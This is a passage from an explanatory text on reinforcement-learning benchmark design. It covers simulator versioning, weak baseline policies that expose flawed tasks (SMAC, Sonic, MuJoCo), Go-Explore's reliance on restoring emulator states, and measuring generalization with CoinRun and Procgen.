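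The simulator keeps changing too. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog*, version 2.1.1 replaced an approximate calculation of the mass and inertia of capsules, the rounded cylinders that make up many simulated limbs. Version 3.8.0, in April 2026, changed the default method for finding contacts between some shapes. Ant-v5 runs on any MuJoCo version from 2.3.3 onwards, so two researchers can both correctly report results on Ant-v5 while using different contact settings. These changes won't affect every robot, and many of the differences are tiny, but the foundation advises anyone who needs exact reproduction to fix the simulator version as well as the seed.

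### Version suffixes and their cost

When maintainers follow Gym's numbering rule, readers can tell which version of a task produced an old result, and anyone can in principle rerun it. This is very valuable for such widely used tasks.

The rule also preserves the bugs. Someone who chooses Humanoid-v4 today still trains without a contact cost, because the foundation maintains that version for reproducibility. Towers and colleagues note that the original Gym has had no updates since October 2022, so people who still import it can't get the v5 corrections. Running v2 or v3 requires the `mujoco-py` interface, which its developers no longer maintain, and since Gymnasium 1.2 these versions have been in a separate package.

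The larger problem is that results in different papers often aren't comparable. A score on Ant could come from any row of the table above. A researcher testing a new algorithm on v5 has to rerun every older algorithm for a fair comparison, and copying the published numbers is much less work. This explains why the maintainers hesitated over version 5. Retiring the tasks, as has happened with some coding benchmarks for language models, would have stopped the confusion from growing, but it would also have left new work without a decade of earlier results to compare against.

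A correction that changes the reward, the observation or the physics should get a new version number, even when the change looks small. If the change to Ant had only been documented, results on the two versions would still not have been comparable, and readers could not have told this from the environment's name.

Most of the trouble came from changes that did not get a new version suffix. The suffix describes the environment's own code, but the contact forces disappeared because of a change in MuJoCo, the simulator it runs on. Researchers can record the simulator version next to the environment name. Maintainers can store the observations and rewards that a fixed sequence of actions produces, and compare them with a fresh run whenever a dependency changes. On Ant, this test would have failed as soon as someone ran it with MuJoCo 2.0. The comparison needs some tolerance, because rounding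 alone makes trajectories drift apart between simulator versions. A short sequence with a few foot impacts is enough to show whether the contact forces are still there.

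## StarCraft, Sonic and walking robots: tasks solved without looking

Replaying a fixed sequence of actions can expose a flaw in a task as well as a change in the simulator, as the Brute showed on some Atari games. More generally, researchers can choose a skill that an environment is meant to measure, build a policy that lacks it, and check the score. If the policy succeeds, the environment doesn't measure that skill. Failure is weaker evidence that it does, because the policy may have failed for another reason, such as poor training.

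### StarCraft battles won by the clock

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), released in 2019, consists of 14 small battles, called maps, in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one soldier, sees only its surroundings and cannot send messages. The team fights an army that the game's built-in AI controls. Researchers used SMAC to study Dec-POMDPs, tasks in which several agents each act on their own incomplete observations.

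If every battle starts in the same state and nothing in it is random, a good policy $\pi$ always produces the same sequence of states, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t))$, so each state and action depends only on $t$. A team can then play as well as that policy even if each agent observes only the time step and which soldier it controls.

*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) trained policies with only those two inputs. It first used MAPPO, a team version of PPO, then tried QMIX, which extends DQN to teams, on the maps that MAPPO's time-only policy had not fully solved. On four maps, including `2s3z` and `3s5z`, the time-only MAPPO policy did as well as one with normal observations. On `27m_vs_30m`, where the enemy has three extra soldiers, it won often, but clearly less often than the normal policy. Ellis and colleagues counted only four maps on which neither method learned a good time-only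 policy, including `corridor`, where six soldiers must block a narrow passage against 24 attackers.

The time-only policies still received SMAC's list of each agent's legal actions, and attacking an enemy is legal only when that enemy is in range. The results therefore probably overstate what a completely blind team could do.

Ellis and colleagues also hid all observations from a network and trained it to predict the values that a fully trained QMIX team assigned to its situation. For most of a battle, the network's typical error was only 5–10% of the average value. This is weaker evidence than the win rates, because if a team wins nearly every battle at the same pace, elapsed time predicts its future reward well even when its soldiers choose their actions by watching the enemy.

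### What SMACv2 repaired

SMACv2 draws each soldier's type at random from three options before every battle. It also randomises starting positions, either placing the armies as mirror images or surrounding the agents' team with enemies. SMAC gave all soldiers the same sight and attack ranges, but SMACv2 gives them different ones, mostly taken from the original game.

With five soldiers of three types, there are $3^5 = 243$ ways to assign types to agents, before counting positions. A time-only policy has to use the same plan for all of them, and it failed to learn to play well on any SMACv2 map. Policies with normal observations won roughly half their battles against equal armies, but very few when the enemy had extra soldiers. Each result comes from three training runs.

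SMACv2 therefore requires agents to look, but it may not require them to cope with missing information. In *AgentMixer* (2024), policies that received the full state of the battle performed similarly to ordinary SMACv2 policies. Ellis and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and added a harder variant in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it. They had to remove the list of legal actions, because with the list it made little difference whether the other agents could see the enemy. Without the list, teams came close to solving some maps when everyone could see the enemy, but struggled when only the first agent was sure to.

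Later audits suggest that the weakness extends well beyond StarCraft. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) examined 37 scenarios for cooperating agents and found that memory of past observations significantly improved performance in only 43% of them. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) found that many common benchmarks don't require policies to reason over time or base their behaviour on observations. Researchers still use the original SMAC, sometimes alongside its successor, as in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

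### Sonic: run right, then replay

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark of 58 Sonic the Hedgehog levels, designed to test whether experience on some levels helps an agent learn others faster. Researchers may train on 47 levels for as long as they like, and an agent then gets 1 million decisions on each of the other 11. On each level, the agent earns up to 9,000 points in proportion to the distance covered, plus up to 1,000 for speed.

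One of its baselines was a script called JERK (Just Enough Retained Knowledge), which ignores the screen and the training levels. It works as follows:

1. Run right for 100 decisions, jumping at random.
2. If the total reward hasn't risen, run left for 70 decisions while jumping, then go right again.
3. When the episode ends, save the actions up to the point where the total reward was highest.
4. In later episodes, either explore again or replay the saved sequence with the best average score.

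The chance of replaying starts at 25% and reaches 100% three quarters of the way through the test.

| Method | Average score during the test | Score at the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| PPO | 1,489 | 1,755 |
| JERK | 1,904 | 2,307 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 | 3,706 |
| Rainbow, trained first on the 47 levels | 2,969 | 3,704 |
| PPO, trained first on the 47 levels | 3,128 | 3,926 |
| People | 7,438 | not given |

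JERK beat ordinary PPO on 7 of the 11 levels and beat all four deep learning results on three. On Lava Reef it scored only 267, a tenth of Rainbow's score. An agent can therefore score about 1,900 on this benchmark without vision. JERK's programmers already knew that Sonic should run right and jump, which gave it help that PPO lacked, so the comparison doesn't show that PPO is a poor algorithm. Human players score far enough above JERK for the benchmark to remain informative at higher scores.

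The benchmark already had a form of sticky actions, which delayed each new action by one frame (a sixtieth of a second) with probability 0.25. Unlike on Atari, the delay could never exceed one frame. JERK mostly holds the same direction and keeps the jump button down for 16 frames at a time, so a one-frame delay rarely matters much.

### Walking with a linear policy

In the MuJoCo locomotion tasks, the weak policy usually receives the observations but is simple. A linear policy computes each joint force as a weighted sum of the observations, $a = Ms$, where $M$ is a table of weights. For the two-legged HalfCheetah robot, $M$ has 6 rows and 17 columns, or 102 weights, while a typical neural network has thousands.

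*Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) trained linear policies on six Gym tasks and compared them with published neural network scores. On Swimmer, the linear policy scored 362 and the neural network 131. On the other five tasks, the linear policy reached 79–94% of the neural network's score with its exploration noise on, and 86–99% with the noise off. The neural network scores came from a single algorithm, so a better one might have widened the neural network's lead on those five tasks.

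Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, also simplified the training. Their method adds a small random table $\delta_k$ to the weights, runs an episode, subtracts the same table, and runs another. It then moves the weights towards whichever change scored better:

$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\left(r_k^{+}-r_k^{-}\right)\delta_k$$

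Here $r_k^+$ and $r_k^-$ are the two episode scores, $b$ is the number of random tables used, $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The best Humanoid policies found by random search averaged more than 11,500 points, the highest reported at the time. But on HalfCheetah, random search reached 5,024, while Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a deep learning method, scored about 11,500.

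Recht wrote in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the benchmarks seem to be more about exploiting MuJoCo's approximations than about learning reasonable ways to walk. Some of the Humanoid policies support this view, since they hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. But SAC's lead on HalfCheetah shows that some tasks still separate simple methods from stronger ones.

### Walking by rhythm alone

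Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, removed the observations as well. Each joint $i$ follows a wave,

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i$$

where $q_i$ is the desired joint position, $a_i$ the size of the swing, $\varphi_i$ its timing relative to the other joints and $b_i$ its centre. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed in the upper half of the wave and another in the lower half, and all joints share these two speeds. A search algorithm tunes about a dozen numbers per robot, using only the total score of each episode.

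The table gives average scores over 10 training runs of 1 million steps. The linear column uses Mania and colleagues' method.

| Task | Waves | Linear | PPO | SAC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Swimmer | 356 | 267 | 334 | 240 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 2,195 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,538 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 444 | 1,817 | 3,192 |
| Ant | 1,235 | 1,241 | 796 | 4,514 |

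The paper reports the same PPO score and error margin for Hopper and Walker2d, so one of the two entries is probably a copying mistake.

The waves scored highest on Swimmer and beat PPO on HalfCheetah and Ant, but SAC scored far higher than the waves on the other four tasks. The Ant result is less impressive than it looks, because the waves scored only 235 points more than a motionless robot would get from the healthy bonus, and PPO scored less than that bonus.

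The waves do depend on some sensing, because a standard controller turns each desired position into a force by comparing it with the joint's actual position and speed. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment, since real robots usually provide one. The policy still has no information about whether the robot is tilting or falling.

After training, noise in a single sensor quickly reduced SAC's scores but had no effect on the waves. Pushing the robot about 50 times per episode lowered the waves' scores, because they cannot respond to a push. A real four-legged robot the size of a cat moved at 0.04 metres per second with SAC, down from 0.81 in simulation, and at 0.36 with the waves, down from 0.55. Neither policy had trained with randomised physics, which might have helped SAC.

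### Why weak policies succeed

These tasks start almost the same way every time, and an agent can predict most of what happens in them. Rajeswaran and colleagues blame narrow starting states and early termination for the brittle policies they saw in the Gym tasks. Their walking robot always started upright, and the episode ended if it fell, so it never had to learn to get up. It walked well until a small push put it in a posture it had not experienced in training, and then it fell. Their swimmer could not turn if something changed its heading.

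They then made the tasks more varied. The walker began some episodes lying on the ground, and the swimmer and ant started facing random directions. They also removed the termination rules, rewarded getting up or turning, and changed some of the robots' masses and strengths. On the new walking task, the linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient than those of richer policies. The best policy beat a neural network and was still fairly simple, a weighted sum of 500 fixed wave-shaped functions of the observations.

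One experiment compared training with termination, without termination from the usual narrow starts, and from varied starts, to find out which change made policies robust. In the tests, the hopper and walker were pushed for half a second and the swimmer was turned, neither of which had happened in training. Varied starts were important for the best results.

An agent has to use its observations to deal with randomness only if the randomness changes which action is best. Sonic's one-frame delays usually leave the best action the same, so JERK could ignore them. SMACv2's random armies change whom a soldier should attack and from how far away.

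### The case for keeping simple tasks

Mania and colleagues accept that researchers can use simulated control problems for "beta testing new ideas", provided they first establish simple baselines. A task with a known simple solution is well suited to debugging. If SAC scores 240 on Swimmer and a pair of waves scores 356, SAC or its settings must be at fault, because the task can be solved. Such tests are also quick, since training the waves on HalfCheetah took two minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with 80 for SAC.

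A task can also be hard to learn even when its solution is simple. Ellis and colleagues note that SMAC's action sequences, such as concentrating fire on one enemy, may be difficult to discover. SMAC can therefore measure how well an algorithm searches, at least until most algorithms win nearly every battle, which had largely happened by 2022. A high win rate is weak evidence that a team can react to the unexpected, which researchers had been using SMAC to test.

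### Testing an environment before training

A designer can run four weak policies before paying for a large training run.

| Policy | What it lacks | What a good score means |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Any choice | The reward is easy to collect by accident |
| One constant action | Any change of behaviour | The task pays for doing nothing, or for one simple habit |
| Time only | Any reaction to events | One sequence of actions suits every episode |
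| Linear | Complex decisions | The task doesn't need a neural network |

The random and constant policies need no training. The constant policy is worth trying with every action, or with several strengths of each force. A constant force may not keep a robot like Humanoid upright, so it also helps to calculate from the reward formula what the robot would earn by standing still. Rajeswaran and colleagues counted Humanoid as learned at 5,280 points, but Mania and colleagues rejected that threshold as meaningless for locomotion because of the healthy bonus.

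For the time-only policy, a wrapper can replace the observation with a clock, so that the usual learning code runs unchanged:

```python
class ClockOnly(gym.Wrapper):
    def __init__(self, env):
        super().__init__(env)
        self.rates = np.geomspace(0.003, 3.0, 16)
        self.observation_space = gym.spaces.Box(-1, 1, (16,), np.float32)

    def clock(self):
        return np.sin(self.t * self.rates).astype(np.float32)

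    def reset(self, **kwargs):
        self.t = 0
        _, info = self.env.reset(**kwargs)
        return self.clock(), info

    def step(self, action):
        self.t += 1
        _, reward, terminated, truncated, info = self.env.step(action)
        return self.clock(), reward, terminated, truncated, info
```

A network can choose different actions at neighbouring steps more easily from the 16 waves of different speeds than from a single rising number. The designer must also check that the policy receives no other information, such as SMAC's list of legal actions, which could arrive through `info`.

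A weak policy needs enough training and several runs before the designer can conclude that it fails. When Raffin and colleagues tripled the training budget, the waves' score rose from 2,400 to 4,003 on HalfCheetah and from 1,235 to 2,130 on Ant. Results also vary between runs. Across 100 random seeds, Mania and colleagues' method succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% on Walker2d. The designer wants to know whether a weak policy can succeed at all, so the best run is the one that counts, as long as its policy repeats the score on new episodes.

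If the time-only policy does nearly as well as a fully trained agent, the designer can vary the starting states and run that policy again. Testing other skills takes a different weak policy. For a task meant to require memory, it is a policy that sees only the current observation, and for a coding benchmark it can be as simple as an empty submission.

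## Go-Explore: using access to the simulator's internals

An agent can also score well through privileged access, which means using resources the task doesn't allow, such as hidden information or simulator functions that an ordinary player lacks. The best-known dispute about privileged access concerns the Go-Explore algorithm's record scores on Montezuma's Revenge, which Uber AI Labs announced in November 2018.

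### Why Montezuma's Revenge is hard

In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a rope and jump over a rolling skull to reach a key. Most mistakes cost a life, and the game gives no points before the key. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) reports that ordinary learning algorithms usually fail to leave this room, one of 24 in the first level. The best method before Go-Explore averaged 11,347 points.

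Suppose an agent must make 20 moves to reach its first reward, and at each move one of its two actions kills it. Random play succeeds about once in $2^{20}$ attempts, or one in a million. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) showed in a simple example that the running time of standard methods grows exponentially with the number of states between rewards.

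Researchers had tried to improve exploration by giving agents a bonus for reaching new places. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) attribute the limited success of this approach to two faults. One is detachment. For example, an agent at the entrance to two mazes may explore half of the west maze, switch to the east one and never go back, because the path to the unexplored half no longer earns a bonus.

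The other fault is derailment, where random exploration stops the agent from getting back to a distant place. If a route takes 500 decisions, any random action is fatal, and 1% of actions are random, the agent completes the route with probability $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%. Cutting the rate to 0.1% raises this to 61%, but then the agent hardly explores once it arrives.

Pitfall is even harder. It has only 32 positive rewards in 255 rooms, and many actions reduce the score by a few points, so most algorithms learn to stand still.

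### How Go-Explore works

Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached. It groups similar screens into a cell, and for each cell it stores a saved emulator state, the score so far and the actions that led there. The archive begins with the starting position and grows by repeating four steps:

1. Choose a cell at random, favouring those that exploration has seldom visited.
2. Restore the emulator state saved for that cell.
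3. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous one 95% of the time so that the character keeps moving in one direction.
4. Assign each screen along the way to a cell. Add any new cell to the archive, and replace the stored route to a known cell if the new one is better (a higher score, for instance, or fewer steps).

Go-Explore chooses a cell with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{C+1}$, where $C$ is the number of exploration rounds that have visited it. A cell visited in 99 rounds is a tenth as likely to be chosen as an unvisited one.

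The 2018 version defined a cell by shrinking the screen to 11 × 8 pixels with eight shades of grey. Screens that looked the same after this reduction belonged to the same cell. The 2021 version sets the size and number of shades automatically for each game.

In Gymnasium's Atari environments, saving and restoring takes two calls:

```python
game = env.unwrapped
saved = game.clone_state()
env.step(action)            # try a move
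game.restore_state(saved)   # take it back
```

These calls restore the emulator but not the wrappers around it. Stacked frames, a time-limit counter or the last action stored by a sticky-action wrapper keep their old values, so restoring only the emulator can put the agent in a situation that ordinary play could never produce. By default, `clone_state` leaves out the random number generator. If a designer includes it, a search can test in advance which actions will stick.

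This phase uses no neural network. Random actions from restored states still reached an average of 37 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 22 for the previous best method.

The exploration phase produces a fixed sequence of actions that works only in the noise-free game. A second phase, called robustification, therefore trains a neural network using the sequence as a demonstration.

For this they adapted Salimans and Chen's backward algorithm. The agent starts near the end of the demonstration and learns to finish from there. Each time it succeeds often enough, the starting point moves back a little, until the agent can play from the beginning. In the 20-move example, it needs about two tries at each of 20 starting points, or at most about 420 moves if it remembers every correct move it finds. Salimans and Chen report that the training needed grows with the square of the distance between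 rewards instead of exponentially.

The agent learns to maximise reward rather than copy the demonstrated actions, so it can outscore its demonstration. On Pitfall, one network reached 64,616 points after training on a sequence that scored 22,505. The network plays from the screen alone, but its training also restores saved states, so Go-Explore depends on access to the simulator's internals in both phases.

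### Scores with and without extra help

The table gives average scores. "Domain knowledge" means that the programmers defined cells by the character's position and room and, for Montezuma's Revenge, also by the level and the keys held.

| Version | Noise in testing | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, domain knowledge | Pitfall, domain knowledge |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| November 2018 | Up to 30 no-ops | 35,410 | 469,209 | over 21,000 |
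| Same networks | Sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 | 4,655 |
| December 2018, retrained with sticky actions | Sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 | 20,527 |
| 2021 | Sticky actions | 43,791 | about 1.73 million | 102,571 |
| 2021, returning by learned policy | Sticky actions | not reported | 97,728 | 20,093 |

Lehman and colleagues reverse the two Montezuma's Revenge scores in the second row, almost certainly by mistake. A network that scored 35,410 under mild noise would not double its score under harsher, unfamiliar noise.

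Sticky actions cut the original networks' scores by 45% without domain knowledge and by 85% with it. Retraining with sticky actions recovered nearly all of the original score without domain knowledge and more than half of the score with it.

Domain knowledge multiplied the 2021 score on Montezuma's Revenge by about 40. On Pitfall, it raised the score from 6,954, just above the human average of 6,463, to nearly the maximum of 112,000. Many Pitfall rooms look identical, so a shrunken image isn't enough to distinguish them. Small hand-written programs extracted the position and room from the pixels, but the final network never received this information. Domain knowledge alone doesn't explain the result, since a method that gives bonuses for reaching new cells scored only 12,240 on Montezuma's Revenge with the same information.

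In the 2021 test, the researchers picked the best saved network from each training run and tested it again on 1,000 new episodes, so that a lucky score during selection would not inflate the result. In a preprint with the same title, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) reported an average score of 1,731,645 on Montezuma's Revenge, above the human world record of 1.2 million. They had to patch a bug in the Arcade Learning Environment that stopped the score at a million. Gym's limit of 400,000 frames also held the score down. Without it, one agent often passed 40 million points in the equivalent of 58 hours of play.

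Computing power also contributed. The version without domain knowledge used 30 billion frames, 150 times the usual budget, although some competing methods used about as many.

### Whether Go-Explore solved the benchmark

Irpan (2018) criticized Go-Explore on his blog the day after the announcement. He objected that Lehman and colleagues had compared their no-op scores with a rival's scores under sticky actions, but he thought retraining could easily fix this, and it largely did. He was more concerned that Go-Explore's training needed a game that it could restore or replay exactly, while the rival had learned without doing either.

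Irpan places benchmarks on a spectrum. At one end are problems such as chess and self-driving cars, which people want solved by any means. At the other are small control tasks that anyone could solve with the equations of motion, but researchers withhold the equations to test whether a general method can succeed without them. He places most reinforcement learning benchmarks, including Atari, near the control-task end. On that view, restoring simulator states gives an agent access that the benchmark was meant to withhold.

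He compared Go-Explore to a 2017 program that scored a million points on Ms. Pac-Man, where the human high score was 266,330. The program stored its moves whenever it completed a level and replayed them the next time it reached that level. Without this trick, it scored about 25,000.

He also doubted that a solution from a noise-free game could always be made robust. His example is an archer with two targets, a tiny one worth 100 points and a wide one worth 50. Without wind, the archer can hit either and should aim for the tiny one. If wind cuts the chance of a hit to 10% for the tiny target and 80% for the wide one, the average rewards become

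$$0.1 \times 100 = 10 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8 \times 50 = 40$$

If the exploration phase ran without wind, it would give the second phase a demonstration of the wrong shot. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations help only if roughly following them still earns a high score under noise. They write in the preprint that this problem was not a major obstacle in their experiments but could be one elsewhere.

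Lehman and colleagues defended their noise-free training in December 2018. They argued that simulators are available for many practical problems, and that nearly all can be made deterministic and restorable. Algorithms also needed so much experience, and took so many unsafe actions, that most applications would have to train in simulation anyway. They reasoned that a robot that reliably finds survivors after a disaster is just as useful if its training began without noise. They conceded that a system learning directly in the real world has to face noise from the start, and that a rival method still held the record for the version of the task with noise during training.

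Ecoffet and colleagues later tested the argument on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. PPO found no reward in a billion frames, while Go-Explore produced a reliable policy in 198 of 200 runs. This is good evidence that restoring states helps with a practical kind of task. But the cells came from MuJoCo's internal state, and the experiment didn't test the transfer from simulator to real robot, which Irpan had been pessimistic about.

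Stronger evidence comes from the variant in the last row of the scores table, which never restores a state and trains with sticky actions throughout. Its neural network learns to travel to a chosen cell by following the sequence of cells that led there before, and earns a small reward for each one it reaches. The network also does part of the exploring, and by the end of training it found over four times as many new cells as random actions did.

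This variant scored about eight times as much on Montezuma's Revenge as the bonus method with the same domain knowledge, so remembering places and returning to them helps even without privileged access to the emulator. But the version that restores states scored 18 times as much as this variant, which suggests that much of the headline figure depended on that access. Some of the gap may be due to training time, since the variant's scores were still rising when its runs ended. All its tests used domain-knowledge cells, so its performance without either domain knowledge or restored states is unknown.

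Go-Explore solved the version of Montezuma's Revenge in which the simulator can be restored to a saved state. Its million-point scores don't belong in the same ranking as scores from methods that learned without restoring, because the gap comes from both a better idea and an easier task.

### Searching, demonstrations and game interfaces

In the original Atari paper, Bellemare and colleagues had already reported results for learning algorithms separately from results for planners, which searched ahead in the emulator before each move.

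The games are still hard with perfect foresight. Looking one second ahead at 60 frames per second, with 18 possible actions per frame, means considering $18^{60}$ sequences, or about $10^{75}$. One planner, UCT, therefore concentrates its search on the more promising branches. Between them, UCT and a simpler search beat every learning agent and simple baseline on 49 of 55 games. On Asterix, UCT scored 290,700 and the best learning agent scored 987. Each choice took about 15 seconds, so a full five-minute game would take 15 hours.

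These planners still scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Ecoffet and colleagues report that Go-Explore's exploration phase outperforms the planning algorithms that others had tested on Atari. This comparison is fairer than the one with learning algorithms because the planners also restore states. A planner needs the emulator whenever it plays, whereas Go-Explore's finished network needs only the screen.

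In Salimans and Chen's original experiment, the agent restored states in training, but a single demonstration showed it where to go, so it hardly had to explore. It reached a high score of 74,500 on Montezuma's Revenge. This result is evidence about learning from a demonstration, and a high score can't be compared directly with Go-Explore's averages.

Access can also mean better observations. Toromanoff and colleagues cite OpenAI Five's match at Dota 2 and DeepMind's AlphaStar match at StarCraft II as examples of testing programs against champions. Both programs received the game's state as data through a programming interface instead of playing from the screen. In its first matches against professionals, AlphaStar could also observe all visible units on the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move the camera, and it lost a live match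 to Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, whom the earlier version had beaten 5–0. One match is too little to show how much the wider view helped, but the first results don't show whether the program would win with a human player's view.

### Stating what an agent may use

Access rules can change a ranking even when researchers agree about the scores. Ecoffet and colleagues gave the previous best result on Pitfall as zero because they excluded methods tested without sticky actions, some of which had scored points. Yet their comparison included both agents that had restored simulator states during training and agents that had not.

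A benchmark should therefore have separate rules for training and testing that specify whether an agent may restore states, read hidden variables, use demonstrations or receive hand-made features. For testing, a designer can enforce the rules by running the environment in a separate process that accepts only `reset` and `step`. Hiding `restore_state` behind a wrapper is not enough, because code in the same Python program can usually reach the emulator underneath. Coding tasks for language models need the same precaution, because a repository may still contain the solution.

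| Setting | Access in training | Access in testing | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning with sticky actions | Screen, reward and normal resets | Screen | The method can learn the game by playing it |
| Go-Explore, restoring states | Saved states, with no noise while exploring | Screen, with sticky actions | A restorable simulator can yield a policy that copes with this noise |
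| Go-Explore, returning by learned policy | Screen and hand-made cells, with sticky actions | Screen and a list of cells to reach | Returning before exploring works without restoring states |
| Starting from demonstration states | Saved states and a demonstration | Screen | The method can learn a long task once it has been shown a solution |
| Planning with the emulator | None needed | Saved states before every move | The search finds good moves when it has a perfect simulator |
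| OpenAI Five and the first AlphaStar matches | Game state through an interface | The same | The program plays well with that information, which is not a person's view |

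## CoinRun and Procgen: testing on unseen levels

Tests with sticky actions showed that Go-Explore's final networks could cope with delayed moves in Montezuma's Revenge, but not whether they could cope with rooms they had never trained in. Most Atari research has this limit because it trains and tests on the same game, so an agent that has learned to jump over skulls gets the same score as one that has learned to jump at a certain spot on the screen. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) calls sticky actions a superficial remedy, because the agent still meets nearly identical states in every episode.

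Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much an agent can memorise despite such noise. Their agents walked through mazes, collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones. The agents earned the maximum reward in training whether they had 10 mazes or 10,000, but those trained on 10 did badly on new mazes. The researchers then flipped the sign of each object's reward at random in the training mazes. With a 50% chance of a flip, an object's appearance doesn't predict its value, so an agent can do well only by memorising each maze. Agents with few training mazes still came close to the maximum reward. Sticky actions and random starting positions did not reliably prevent this memorising, or expose it when added at test time. This is probably because a delayed move doesn't change which objects are good, so an agent that recognises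 the maze can correct its course.

### Separate levels for training and testing

The alternative is to test the agent on levels it has never played. Few games have enough levels for this, so researchers write a program that generates them. The program uses a seed to choose the layout, the obstacles and the artwork. The same seed always produces the same level, so a range of seeds defines a training set. In Procgen, the suite that Cobbe and colleagues released, the split takes two settings:

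```python
from procgen import ProcgenEnv

train = ProcgenEnv(num_envs=64, env_name="coinrun", distribution_mode="easy",
                   start_level=0, num_levels=200, rand_seed=1)
test = ProcgenEnv(num_envs=64, env_name="coinrun", distribution_mode="easy",
                  start_level=200, num_levels=0, rand_seed=2)
```

Training uses seeds 0 to 199. Testing uses any seed from 200 onwards, because setting `num_levels=0` removes the upper limit. `rand_seed` controls which permitted levels appear.

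The generalization gap is the average score on training levels minus the average score on unseen ones. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, define it in this way for a policy $\pi$ with $N$ training seeds and $M$ test seeds:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi,\ell_i^{\text{train}}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} R(\pi,\ell_j^{\text{test}})$$

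Here $R(\pi,\ell)$ is the total reward the policy collects in one episode on level $\ell$. A large gap means that the agent has overfitted, that is, learned things that help only on its training levels.

### CoinRun: how many levels an agent needs

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure this gap. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and other obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. The only reward is for the coin, so the average score gives the percentage of levels solved.

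The researchers trained nine agents with PPO for 256 million steps each. Eight had between 100 and 16,000 training levels, and the ninth got a new level in every episode, about 2 million in all. At that rate, an agent with 500 levels plays each of them roughly 4,000 times. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets, and ran it with two networks, the small three-layer one from DeepMind's 2015 DQN and a larger, deeper one from a system called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

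| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Large network, training | Large network, unseen |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 500 levels, the large network's gap is $99.2 - 80.3 = 18.9$ percentage points. It shrinks to 1.8 points at 4,000 levels and almost disappears at 16,000. The small network still has a gap of 11.8 points at 4,000 levels. With 100 levels, the large network doesn't help.

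The gap between training and test scores can shrink because an agent does worse on the training levels. As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 4,000, the small network's gap fell by about 21 points, but 9 of those came from lower training scores. Researchers therefore need to report the score on unseen levels as well as the gap.

Cobbe and colleagues tried several standard supervised-learning methods for reducing overfitting, using 500 training levels. These included penalising large weights, switching off random parts of the network during training (dropout), rescaling the signals inside the network (batch normalisation) and covering random rectangles of the image with random colours. All of them raised the score on unseen levels, though dropout helped less than the weight penalty. Combining three of them worked only slightly better than the best one alone, which suggests that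 they address similar causes of overfitting.

Randomness in the agent's actions helped more than any of these methods. The researchers either replaced some actions with random ones or gave PPO a larger bonus for keeping its choices varied. CoinRun agents could learn a rule that works on every level, and noise may have pushed them towards it. In the maze experiments, noise did not stop agents from memorising, perhaps because the mazes with flipped rewards had no such rule.

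The number of levels needed to close the gap depends on the game. In a variant of CoinRun with several coins scattered over a larger level, the gap closed at about 4,000 levels. In randomly generated mazes, where the agent saw only a 9 × 9 grid of squares around it, the large network still had a gap of 5.5 points at 32,000 levels and needed about 128,000 to close it.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau found that Gym's control tasks needed far fewer training seeds. On CartPole, the agent did not overfit when it received four numbers describing the cart and pole, but it did when it received images. A simulated arm that threw a ball into a randomly placed box needed only about five training seeds. When the researchers added four wrong boxes and told the arm which one to aim for, it overfitted even with 100 seeds. A training set large enough for one task can therefore be far too small for a slightly more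 varied one.

### Procgen: 16 games

CoinRun became the first of Procgen's 16 games, which resemble Atari and other arcade games. In Heist, for example, the player collects coloured keys in a maze to unlock a gem. All the games use the same 15 actions and 64 × 64 colour images, so the same learning code runs on each.

| Setting | Training levels | Training steps | Computing time per game |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
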